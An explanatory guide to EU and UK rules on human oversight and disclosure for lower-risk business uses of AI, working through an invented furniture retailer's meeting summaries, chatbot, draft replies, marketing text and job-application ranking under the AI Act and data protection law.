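# Human oversight and disclosure for low-risk uses of AI in business

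## What is a low-risk use of AI, and which rules touch it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can check what an AI system produces and can correct or stop it. Disclosure means telling people that AI is being used in something that concerns them. The rules for both are most detailed where AI helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies also use AI for lower-stakes tasks, such as summarising meetings, drafting letters, answering customers' routine questions and writing marketing text. The rules for these tasks are less detailed and are spread across several laws that use different terms.

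Most of this office work relies on generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Text generators use a language model, which developers train on a very large body of writing to predict the next likely fragment of text, then train further to follow instructions. When asked to summarise a meeting transcript, the model produces the summary by predicting one fragment after another. A single model can therefore summarise, translate, draft and answer questions without separate programming for each task. This method produces fluent wording whether or not the content is right, so a summary can read well even if it credits a decision to the wrong colleague.

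The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers more than generative AI. Its definition of an AI system, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A tool that only gives scores can therefore count as an AI system. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude traditional out-of-office emails and quick answers that follow fixed rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

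### Five uses in one company

Take an invented online furniture retailer with 200 staff. It has its offices in the EU and sells to customers there and in the UK. It uses AI in five ways:

- **(a) Meeting summaries.** An assistant inside the video-call software transcribes meetings and sends the participants a summary with a list of tasks.
- **(b) Draft replies to customers.** When a customer writes about a late sofa or a scratched table, a tool proposes an answer. An employee edits it, or doesn't, and sends it.
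- **(c) A website chatbot.** It answers questions about delivery, returns and product sizes at any hour, with no employee in between.
- **(d) Product descriptions and a sustainability report.** The marketing team generates the text for thousands of catalogue pages, and also much of a yearly public report on the company's timber and its emissions.
- **(e) Ranking of job applications.** Recruitment software reads the applications for each vacancy and puts them in order for the hiring manager.

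Each use raises questions of oversight, meaning who checks the output, and disclosure, meaning who learns what about the use. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, the chatbot may carry a clear notice while nobody checks its answers, or an employee may rewrite a draft reply line by line without the customer ever learning that AI wrote the first version.

The preamble to the AI Act also treats oversight and disclosure separately. Its *Recital 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "human agency and oversight" and "transparency" as separate items among seven non-binding principles that a group of experts drew up for the Commission in 2019. Under these principles, oversight means that people can appropriately control and supervise the system. Transparency includes making people aware that they are dealing with AI, telling deployers what the system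 can and cannot do, and telling affected people about their rights. However, human review can remove a duty to disclose under certain conditions.

### Providers, deployers, controllers and data subjects

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and two roles matter for a company like the retailer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The software firm that sells the meeting assistant is its provider, and the retailer is its deployer.

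The retailer can become a provider too. The European Commission gives the examples of an organisation that builds a chatbot in-house and a company that modifies an existing generative system with new training data, where each puts the system into service under its own name. Much ordinary tailoring falls between buying a finished product and retraining one. Whether that tailoring makes a company a provider matters because the provider must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. A company can also be both provider and deployer of the same system.

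On the Commission's reading, a deployer is whoever is responsible for the decision to use an AI system and for how the organisation uses it. The role requires no technical skill. The employee who clicks "draft a reply" is not a separate deployer, because the employer holds that responsibility. The employer also keeps it when freelancers do the work on its behalf and under its control. A company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. If the retailer bought its product descriptions from an agency on those terms, the agency would be the deployer.

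The Act also applies to some companies outside the EU. A foreign provider is covered if it places a system on the EU market, and may be covered if people in the EU use the system's output. A foreign deployer of the systems that the guidelines discuss is covered if it foresees that the output will spread and be used in the EU. An American shop that directs AI-made advertising at French customers therefore cannot assume that it is exempt.

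Data protection law defines a different set of roles. Its main texts are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or UK GDPR. Both define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. Data subjects include customers, employees and a supplier's driver mentioned in an email. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

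These roles do not correspond exactly to those in the AI Act. *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), bases them on who has genuine influence and control over the purposes and means of the processing. A contract does not necessarily settle this. The retailer would normally be the controller for its meeting summaries, since it chose to record the meetings, and the software firm would be its processor. If the firm also used the recordings to improve its own models, it would probably be a controller for that use, because the purpose would be its own.

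### The four tiers, and what "low-risk" leaves out

The European Commission describes four levels of risk under the AI Act. At the highest level, the Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second level covers high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems used for sensitive purposes such as sorting CVs or scoring credit. Their obligations will include risk assessment, activity logs, detailed documentation and appropriate human oversight. The third level carries transparency duties. For instance, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and some AI-made content needs a label. The Commission says that the Act introduces no rules for everything else, such as spam filters and AI in video games, and that this last group includes the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU.

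The names of the risk levels vary by source. The Commission uses "transparency risk" for what the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, calls "limited risk" in its overview, *Artificial intelligence act*. The *Risk levels* page of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots among applications without particular risks, but later lists chatbots as "limited risk". It also puts recommendation algorithms in the limited-risk group, under transparency duties, whereas the Commission's guidelines exclude recommender systems from the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. On that duty, the Commission's more detailed text is the better guide for a business such as a furniture shop that suggests matching lamps.

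The Act has no legal class of "low-risk" AI, so none of these bodies is describing one. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 26* page, lists bans, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency duties for certain systems. "Low-risk use" is shorthand, and it is useful if it means a use of AI that is neither prohibited nor high-risk and makes no significant decision about a person. The last condition comes from data protection law, where a significant decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect, such as refusing credit.

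A low-risk AI system can still carry legal duties. The European Commission notes that a system can fall under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which contains the transparency duties, without being high-risk. Its examples include chatbots for customer support and online shops. A company that labels its chatbot "low-risk" and checks no further may miss a legal duty that already applies.

A high-risk system that interacts with people carries the transparency duties as well as its other obligations. Article 50 also has a disclosure rule for emotion recognition, but the Act bans most emotion recognition at work, and disclosure does not make a banned use lawful. The transparency duties can apply at any of the four risk levels, although the Council's pyramid diagram suggests that each system belongs to only one level.

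Article 4 of the Act, on the AI literacy of staff, covers providers and deployers of AI systems in every tier, including the lowest, minimal risk. The Council therefore slightly overstates the case when it writes that the Act neither regulates nor affects minimal-risk systems.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Legislators mostly assigned the risk tiers in advance, by listing practices, purposes and products, rather than leaving companies to estimate the risk of their own tools. The same general-purpose assistant can therefore fall into different tiers depending on whether it is used to tidy up meeting minutes or to screen job applicants.

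### The timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the schedule through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is widely known as the AI omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* takes the change into account. These are the dates that matter for a business user:

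| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions and the AI literacy duty apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, the models beneath most office tools |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 and most of the remaining rules apply, and enforcement of the transparency rules begins |
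| 2 December 2026 | Generative systems already on the market before August lose their extra time to add machine-readable marks; a ban on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent, and on child abuse material, takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk systems for listed purposes, including recruitment (before the omnibus: 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk systems in regulated products (before the omnibus: 2 August 2027) |

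The legislators postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late and the member states had been slow to set up their authorities. They left Article 50 almost unchanged, delaying only the requirement for machine-readable marks, by four months. Cooley, a law firm, lists the disclosure duties for chatbots among the obligations that stayed on their original schedule.

The AI Act's timetable is slightly odd. In December 2026, the provider of a chatbot that recites delivery times will already have a disclosure duty, while the human oversight requirements for recruitment software will still be a year away. If a type and model of recruitment software is lawfully on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once its design changes significantly. If it is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such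 a change.

### Data protection law applies in every tier

The AI Act's tiers and the postponement do not change what the GDPR requires. When the European Parliament and Council reworded Article 2(7) of the AI Act in the omnibus, they kept the principle that the Act does not affect the GDPR, subject to two special provisions on using personal data, one for correcting bias and one for supervised testing. The GDPR applies when an organisation processes personal data. Advisera's *EU GDPR Chapter 1 Article 4* page defines processing as any operation on such data, including collection, recording and storage. For example, a spam filter is in the lowest tier of the AI Act but processes personal data in nearly every message it scans.

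The GDPR applies to personal data even when nobody meant to process it. The ICO's *Tackling misconceptions* page treats incidental processing as processing, and rejects the argument, made by developers of generative AI in a UK consultation, that their handling of personal data was purely incidental. Nobody switches on the retailer's meeting assistant to collect health data, but if a manager mentions that a colleague is off sick with a bad back, the summary may well contain some. A product description of an oak table normally contains no personal data, and the GDPR then doesn't apply to it.

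A business's location rarely exempts it from data protection law either. Article 3 of the GDPR, on the *Chapter I* page of Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, covers controllers with an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing happens. It also covers controllers elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, if the processing relates to that offer. The UK GDPR has a matching rule for people in the UK, so the invented retailer has to follow both.

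The two texts share an origin but are diverging. The UK has amended its version, and all the provisions that affect data protection law are now in force, according to the ICO's *About this guidance* page. The EU may also amend its version. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in the same package as the AI omnibus, but they were still under negotiation when the omnibus took effect, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

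## When does an everyday use stop being low-risk?

Banned practices aside, two tests determine whether a use of AI is still low-risk, the AI Act's test for high-risk systems and data protection law's test for significant decisions. A use can pass one and fail the other. It makes sense to apply the AI Act's test first because it depends on what a system is for, which a company can usually settle when it buys the software. The data protection test depends on what happens to a particular person, so a small change in office routine can alter the result.

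### The AI Act's test: what is the system for?

Office software is seldom part of a regulated product, so for most companies the relevant part of the Act is Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it. A use outside the list does not become high-risk just because it goes badly wrong for a customer.

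The most detailed reading of Annex III is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. That version does not seem to have appeared by early December. Like the draft, it will not be binding, but national authorities will probably use it as a starting point.

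Employment is the area that matters most for an ordinary business. Annex III covers recruitment and selection, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, monitoring or evaluating their performance, and making decisions on their terms of work, promotion or dismissal. The European Commission reads this as including systematic monitoring even if it never affects anyone's pay or hours. Desk booking and travel planning are not covered.

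A shop could also fall under two other high-risk areas without realising it. The entry on essential services covers credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, public benefits and emergency calls, but not refunds or deliveries. If the furniture retailer sold sofas on instalments and used AI to score its customers' creditworthiness, that system would be high-risk. The biometrics entry includes emotion recognition based on data about the body or its behaviour, so it would cover a tool that infers anger from a caller's voice but not one that judges a customer's mood from the words of an email.

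Human review does not affect whether a use is on the list. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change a system's purpose. In one of its examples, a recruitment tool names the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can override the tool, but its rankings are still a main input to their decision, so the tool is high-risk. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, and a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding it.

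"Purpose" here means the use the provider intends, as its instructions, sales material and technical documents describe it. This definition suits recruitment software better than a general assistant that can do almost any office task. If the provider presents such an assistant as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service doesn't exclude it if the advertising promotes it. Taken literally, this could make a widely marketed assistant high-risk even at a company that uses it only to tidy meeting minutes. A cautious buyer can check whether the provider's documents clearly exclude recruitment and staff evaluation.

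### The exemption for minor tasks

Some software works in one of these areas without affecting anybody's chances. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
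- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. Its draft and the examples on the European Commission's help site show how little it can take to lose the exemption, or to bring a harmless tool onto the list:

| Task | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job descriptions | The tool writes up tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | The tool itself works out which qualifications the job needs |
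| CVs | It organises their contents in a searchable database | It scores or ranks the applicants |
| Attendance | It compiles monthly reports from hours that employees entered | It gives the best shifts to workers with the best punctuality and ratings |
| Training | It gives quiz feedback to the employee alone | Its evaluation feeds into appraisals or eligibility for promotion |

The exemption for preparatory tasks is easy to read too broadly. It covers a tool that shows a manager the company's promotion policy, but the Commission would not exempt a tool that recommends a particular person for promotion, because that recommendation is already part of the assessment.

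Article 6(3) also never exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's recruitment decisions, which could qualify under the third condition unless it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It is hard to think of a tool that scores applicants or staff without profiling them, so in practice the exemption mostly helps software that files, formats and schedules.

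The provider, not the customer, makes this assessment. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a buyer can look it up. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but the Council and Parliament kept it. A vendor that sells CV-sorting software as exempt should therefore be able to point to its entry in the database.

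### The data protection test: is there a significant decision?

The second test comes from Article 22 of the GDPR and, in the UK, from Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. These rules apply only when a decision is about a person, significant and solely automated.

EU data protection authorities treat Article 22 as a ban on automated decisions of this kind, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The only exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The UK now allows such decisions as long as the company provides safeguards, but keeps tighter limits for decisions that rest on sensitive data, such as health data. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new UK articles do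 not apply retroactively.

The ICO explained the UK articles in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final text that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still called the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming", so the March text was probably still a draft. On 30 September, a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions with the same powers, according to the government notice *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026).

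**Is there a decision?** The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after some analysis of personal information, that may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. Software that only applies a rule that a person has set does not make a decision. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its checkout rejects the others, the shop made the decision. A lettings platform does make a decision when it refuses someone a lease after weighing their payment behaviour and ratings from past landlords.

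EU authorities are stricter on this point. Their 2017 guidelines treat a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an automated decision, even though the camera only applies a fixed limit. A company subject to both laws shouldn't rely on the British distinction.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, for instance by cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The ICO suggests looking at the effect on a person's finances, job, health, education, housing, reputation, behaviour, choices and access to essential services. A film recommendation normally isn't significant enough. The same decision can affect some people more than others, and the ICO's main example is children.

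The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says that summarising a meeting with generative AI is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect "in most cases", so it usually falls outside these rules too. The qualification matters because the test is the effect on a person, which depends on what someone later does with the summary.

A company sometimes cannot tell which customers a decision will seriously affect. A refused refund of £300 can be a nuisance to one customer and the loss of a month's food budget to another, and an order number doesn't show the difference. The ICO advises applying the safeguards to every decision of that kind unless the company is confident that it can separate the people who are seriously affected from the rest. This costs more than protecting a few people, but the company doesn't have to collect data about its customers' finances just to find out who needs protection.

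A decision is solely automated if no person has a meaningful part in it before it takes effect. One of the ICO's examples is a bank whose software sets credit limits, where a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The decision is still solely automated because that review happens afterwards.

### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for a company to stay outside Article 22 by having software produce only a score and leaving the last step to someone else. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

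The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. It was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender usually cannot explain how the score was produced, and the bureau, which can, would have no duties to the person under Article 22.

The judgment doesn't specify exactly how strong the reliance must be. According to the German court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, so the reliance there was clearly strong. UK courts may take the judgment into account but need not follow it, because it came after Brexit. The reasoning isn't limited to credit. If a hiring manager nearly always follows a recruitment tool's ranking, both the tool's vendor and the employer have reason to ask whether the ranking itself counts as the decision.

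According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO released a report on automated decisions in recruitment alongside its draft guidance. The ICO had looked at about 30 employers and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

Suppose that 200 people apply for a job at the retailer, the software ranks them, and the hiring manager carefully reads the top 20 applications. The ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 180 people, whose applications nobody looked at, even though the manager would honestly say that a human chooses whom to hire. In the ICO's view, an occasional spot check of the rejected applications wouldn't fix this, because there would still be no human involvement in the decisions about people whose applications weren't checked.

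The study is small, so its conclusion is only probable, and it provides little evidence of how common the problem is among employers. It is better evidence that a company's own belief that "a person decides" is not a reliable answer to the test. To answer it, an employer has to trace what happens to rejected applicants.

### The retailer's five uses

Applied to the uses described at the start, the two tests give these results:

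| Use | AI Act | Data protection | Low-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Meeting summaries | Not in Annex III while the tool only records and summarises | Usually no significant effect on anyone | Yes |
| (b) Draft replies to customers | Not in Annex III | The employee decides and the tool supplies wording | Yes, as long as that stays true |
| (c) Website chatbot | Not in Annex III | It gives information about deliveries, returns and sizes, and decides nothing | Yes, though it carries a disclosure duty |
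| (d) Product descriptions and sustainability report | Not in Annex III | Normally no decision about a person, and little or no personal data | Yes |
| (e) Ranking of job applications | High-risk: it evaluates candidates, and profiling rules out the exemption | Significant, and solely automated for anyone whom the ranking alone eliminates | No |

The ranking tool fails the first test no matter how careful the hiring manager is. If the manager read all 200 applications closely and felt free to depart from the ranking, the retailer could fall outside Article 22, but the software would still be high-risk. The AI Act's duties for such software are still a year away, so the data protection rules are the more urgent problem for the retailer.

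Some uses of AI in recruitment are not high-risk. If the same supplier also sells a module that books interviews or sends applicants an acknowledgement, the Commission would exempt it as a narrow procedural task, provided that it is separable. Where several AI components together influence a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system, so a supplier cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a ranking tool into parts that look harmless.

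Draft replies are the least certain of the "yes" answers. Many customer messages will be about late sofa deliveries, where it hardly matters who worded the reply, but some will be about money. If the tool drafts "we are unable to offer a refund" and an employee with a long queue clicks "send", the employee has only nominally taken part in the decision.

### How a use drifts across the line

A low-risk use often becomes significant because someone finds a new use for output that already exists, and rarely because the company decides to make that change.

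The meeting summaries list who promised what, and after six months they form a searchable record of each employee's work. A manager preparing annual appraisals might ask the assistant which team members missed their deadlines. One such question probably doesn't make the assistant a high-risk system, since the Commission's draft focuses on systematic monitoring and evaluation. But if the personnel department then has the assistant draft a performance note on every employee each quarter, the company is using AI to evaluate staff, which is a use listed in Annex III.

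The exemption won't apply to the retailer's assistant, which produces the evaluation itself and profiles the employees in doing so. The Commission exempts a writing assistant that polishes promotion reports after managers have finished their evaluations, because that tool changes no ratings and adds no content.

The retailer may also have acquired the duties of a provider. The European Commission points out that this can happen under Article 25(1) of the Act when a deployer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A provider's duties are much heavier than a deployer's, and a furniture shop is poorly placed to carry them out for software it didn't build. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this rule, so it is not yet clear how much a deployer must change before it takes on these duties.

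Under data protection law, it also matters whether the manager actually decides each appraisal. A manager who knows the employee's work and uses the note as a prompt is still deciding. If a low rating in the note leads to a smaller bonus and the manager merely signs, the note begins to resemble SCHUFA's score. Errors also matter more. Crediting a task to the wrong colleague was a minor irritation when only the participants read the summary, but now it may cost someone money. If the notes mention that an employee was off sick, the stricter rules on health data may also apply.

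The chatbot's role can also change in another way, from giving information to judging claims. At first it tells customers they can return goods within 30 days. Then the retailer connects it to the order system, and it starts refusing refunds after day 30. In the UK, the retailer could argue that its staff made this decision when they set the rule. Later, to save time, the retailer lets the chatbot use photographs of damaged furniture and the customer's history of returns to judge whether a claim is genuine. The software is now evaluating a person's case, and no employee sees the refusal.

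This still wouldn't make the chatbot high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III doesn't list retail refunds. Whether the refusal is "significant" is debatable. The customer may have a legal right to the money, which suggests the refusal has a legal effect, but a wrongly refused customer keeps that right and can enforce it elsewhere. A refusal over a £15 cushion is unlikely to affect someone's finances enough to reach the threshold, but one over a £1,500 bed might. Since the retailer can't tell which customers would suffer hardship, the ICO's advice points to treating all such refusals as significant, or to sending every proposed refusal to an employee who can overturn it.

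Software that drafts replies can also become a tool for monitoring staff, because it records how quickly each employee answers and how often they change the draft. If a team leader starts to rank staff by those figures, the system is being used to evaluate their performance, and the Commission includes responsiveness to customers in the behaviour covered. A version that shows the figures only to the employee concerned, to help them do the job, would stay low-risk.

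In each of these cases, the output's audience or consequences changed, though the software may hardly have changed. A company that repeats the two tests only when it buys new software will miss most of these cases, so it should also repeat them when an existing output goes to new readers or has new consequences.

### Where US rules draw the line

American rules that draw a comparable line tend to list the decisions they cover. Rijo reports that California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. They cover "significant decisions" about financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Refusing a refund on a sofa is not on that list, but ranking job applicants could be covered if no human is properly involved. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 used the term "consequential decision"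 for a similar but longer list that included insurance and legal services. As enacted, it also applied to AI that was only a "substantial factor" in the decision, so it could still cover a system when a human made the final decision. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 amid disputes over its content, and a company with applicants or customers in Colorado should check the current text before relying on the 2024 definitions.

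## Does the law require a person to check low-risk AI output?

No general rule of EU or UK law requires a person to approve each piece of low-risk AI output. The AI Act's duties on human oversight, in Articles 14 and 26, apply only to high-risk systems. The furniture retailer may therefore let its chatbot answer customers unsupervised and publish product descriptions that no employee has read. It is still responsible for the content of both. Duties on staff training, personal data, professional work and misleading statements also apply to low-risk uses, and some are hard to meet without any checking.

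### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Article 14 is about how a system is designed, so it falls mainly on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply it in a form that lets them do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
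- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 14 gives people these powers but mostly doesn't specify how often they must use them. It requires a check of each result only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. A company that has somebody approve every AI-drafted email therefore checks output more often than Article 14 explicitly requires for most high-risk systems.

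The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of a company that uses a high-risk system (the deployer). The company must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can largely decide how to organise its staff to do this. For the retailer, these duties will apply only to the software that ranks job applicants.

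Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examined why the Act mentions automation bias by name. They doubt that making people aware of the bias is enough, because the bias also depends on the software's design and the conditions in which people use it. If they are right, even the strict rules may produce weak checks.

Article 95 of the Act encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes that extend some of these requirements to other systems. The retailer could sign up to such a code for its meeting assistant, but it doesn't have to.

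### The standard for decisions about people

Data protection law has its own strict standard for showing that a company's significant decision is not solely automated. Under the UK GDPR, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's draft guidance explains this legal test through five criteria, which are advisory.

California defines human involvement in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, so there the definition itself is binding. If a person's part in a decision meets it, the technology has not "substantially replaced" human decision-making, and the rules on such technology don't apply. The two standards overlap a good deal:

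| | ICO's draft guidance | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Review and analyse the output |
| Information | Take into account the data and factors behind the decision | Also consider any other information relevant to the decision |
| Knowledge | Have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks | Know how to interpret the output and use it to decide |
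| Authority | Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision | Have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis |
| Influence | Be able to influence the outcome | No separate requirement |

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough. Merely typing in the data doesn't count as involvement, and neither does designing the software, since that happens before anyone knows whom the decision will affect. The company should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

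An ordinary office can meet the standard, as one of the ICO's examples shows. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times. The HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The human involvement is meaningful because the manager made the decision, using the system's data as evidence.

The German data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR in much the same way. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), the guidance from their joint conference (the DSK) for organisations that use AI, requires the person who decides to have real discretion and not a merely formal role. The DSK also lists the usual reasons a role becomes formal, which are too few staff, time pressure and no view of how the AI reached its suggestion. These "must not lead to results being accepted without review", according to the English translation in heise's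 *Data protection conference sets GDPR guidelines for AI applications*.

These rules do not apply to a product description or a routine meeting summary, because neither involves a significant decision. Spot checks are lawful for catalogue text, though they would be no defence for rejecting job applicants. The retailer can review everything, a sample or nothing, subject to the duties below.

### AI literacy: the one AI Act duty on staff in every tier

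Until July 2026, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as quoted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* page. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 4 so that companies must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

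The legislators said that the old duty did not suit every kind of company and especially burdened smaller ones. The new duty is weaker but still binding, and a company that does nothing would breach it just as it would have breached the old one. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new duty an "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. The think tank interface likewise reads it as a duty to adopt measures proportionate to the company's systems and roles.

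The measures must take account of what staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. They must also cover anyone else who operates AI on the company's behalf, such as a freelancer who writes the retailer's catalogue text. AI literacy includes awareness of the harm that AI can cause, so if an employee has never heard that a language model can invent a delivery date, the measures are probably incomplete.

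The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, discusses a case similar to the retailer's. A company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text has to comply with Article 4, and it should tell them about specific risks such as hallucination (plausible but false statements). The Commission also warned that asking staff to read the instructions is often not enough. This advice addressed the old wording of Article 4, but the example still makes sense under the new one.

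Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its *AI literacy* page that Article 4 doesn't require standardised courses, external certificates or an AI officer. It recommends that companies record the content, duration and participants of their AI literacy measures. It also warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. That could matter more to a small company than a fine under the AI Act. If an untrained employee sends a customer AI output containing an invented promise, the customer may be able to use the lack of training as evidence in a claim for damages.

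Article 4 doesn't tell anyone to check a particular email. It requires the company to help its employees understand why they might need to.

### Accuracy and accountability under the GDPR

When AI output contains personal data, the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires that data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The UK GDPR has the same wording. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, having regard to the purposes of the processing. Under Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for complying with the data protection principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. The maximum fine for breaching either provision is €20 million in the EU or £17.5 million in the UK, or 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

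Suppose the summary from the retailer's meeting assistant says that Anna promised to call a supplier, when it was Ben who made the promise. The summary then contains inaccurate personal data about both of them. What is "reasonable" depends on the summary's purpose. If it is only used to remind the participants what to do next, sending it to them the same day and making it easy to correct is probably enough. If the retailer also files it as a record of who keeps their promises, the retailer needs to check it more carefully and should probably ask whether to keep such a record at all.

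Article 5 does not require a human to take the reasonable step. A program that compares the delivery date in a draft reply with the date in the order system could count as one, and it may well catch wrong dates more reliably than a tired employee. But such a program can't easily tell whether Anna or Ben made a promise in a meeting. For free text about people, it is hard to see how a company could meet the accuracy principle if no human ever looked at the output, even afterwards.

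A business needs some evidence to demonstrate accountability. For a low-risk use, a short note may be enough if it says what the tool is for, which errors would matter, who checks for them and how people can get a mistake corrected. Data subjects also have a right under Article 16 to have inaccurate data about them rectified. The DSK points out that this right has to work in practice when an AI tool is involved, so the retailer needs to be able to correct a stored summary.

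### What the authorities advise staff to do

Three data protection authorities have gone beyond the text of Article 5 and described how people should check generative AI. Their documents are for different audiences, and none is binding on the retailer.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They follow a separate data protection regulation, the EUDPR, which has a similar accuracy principle. The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) advises them to monitor output regularly, "including human oversight", and to obtain contractual assurances about accuracy when they buy a system or data. It also advises them to reconsider using a system if they can't maintain accuracy.

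In an EDPS example, an institution uses AI to summarise job applicants' CVs. It first makes sure that the applicants' documents are up to date, and then a person compares each summary with the originals. Because staff use those summaries to decide who is eligible for a job, the example is weak support for checking every summary of a sales meeting. But it suggests that even a seemingly clerical task deserves a full check when a missing line could prevent someone from getting an interview.

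The DSK comes closest to a general duty of review. In its view, users must critically check AI output about people before processing it further, because inaccurate output can make the processing unlawful. Its guidance is for companies as well as public bodies. The guidance is not law, but a German company would be unwise to ignore it, because it shows how the authorities that can fine the company interpret the law.

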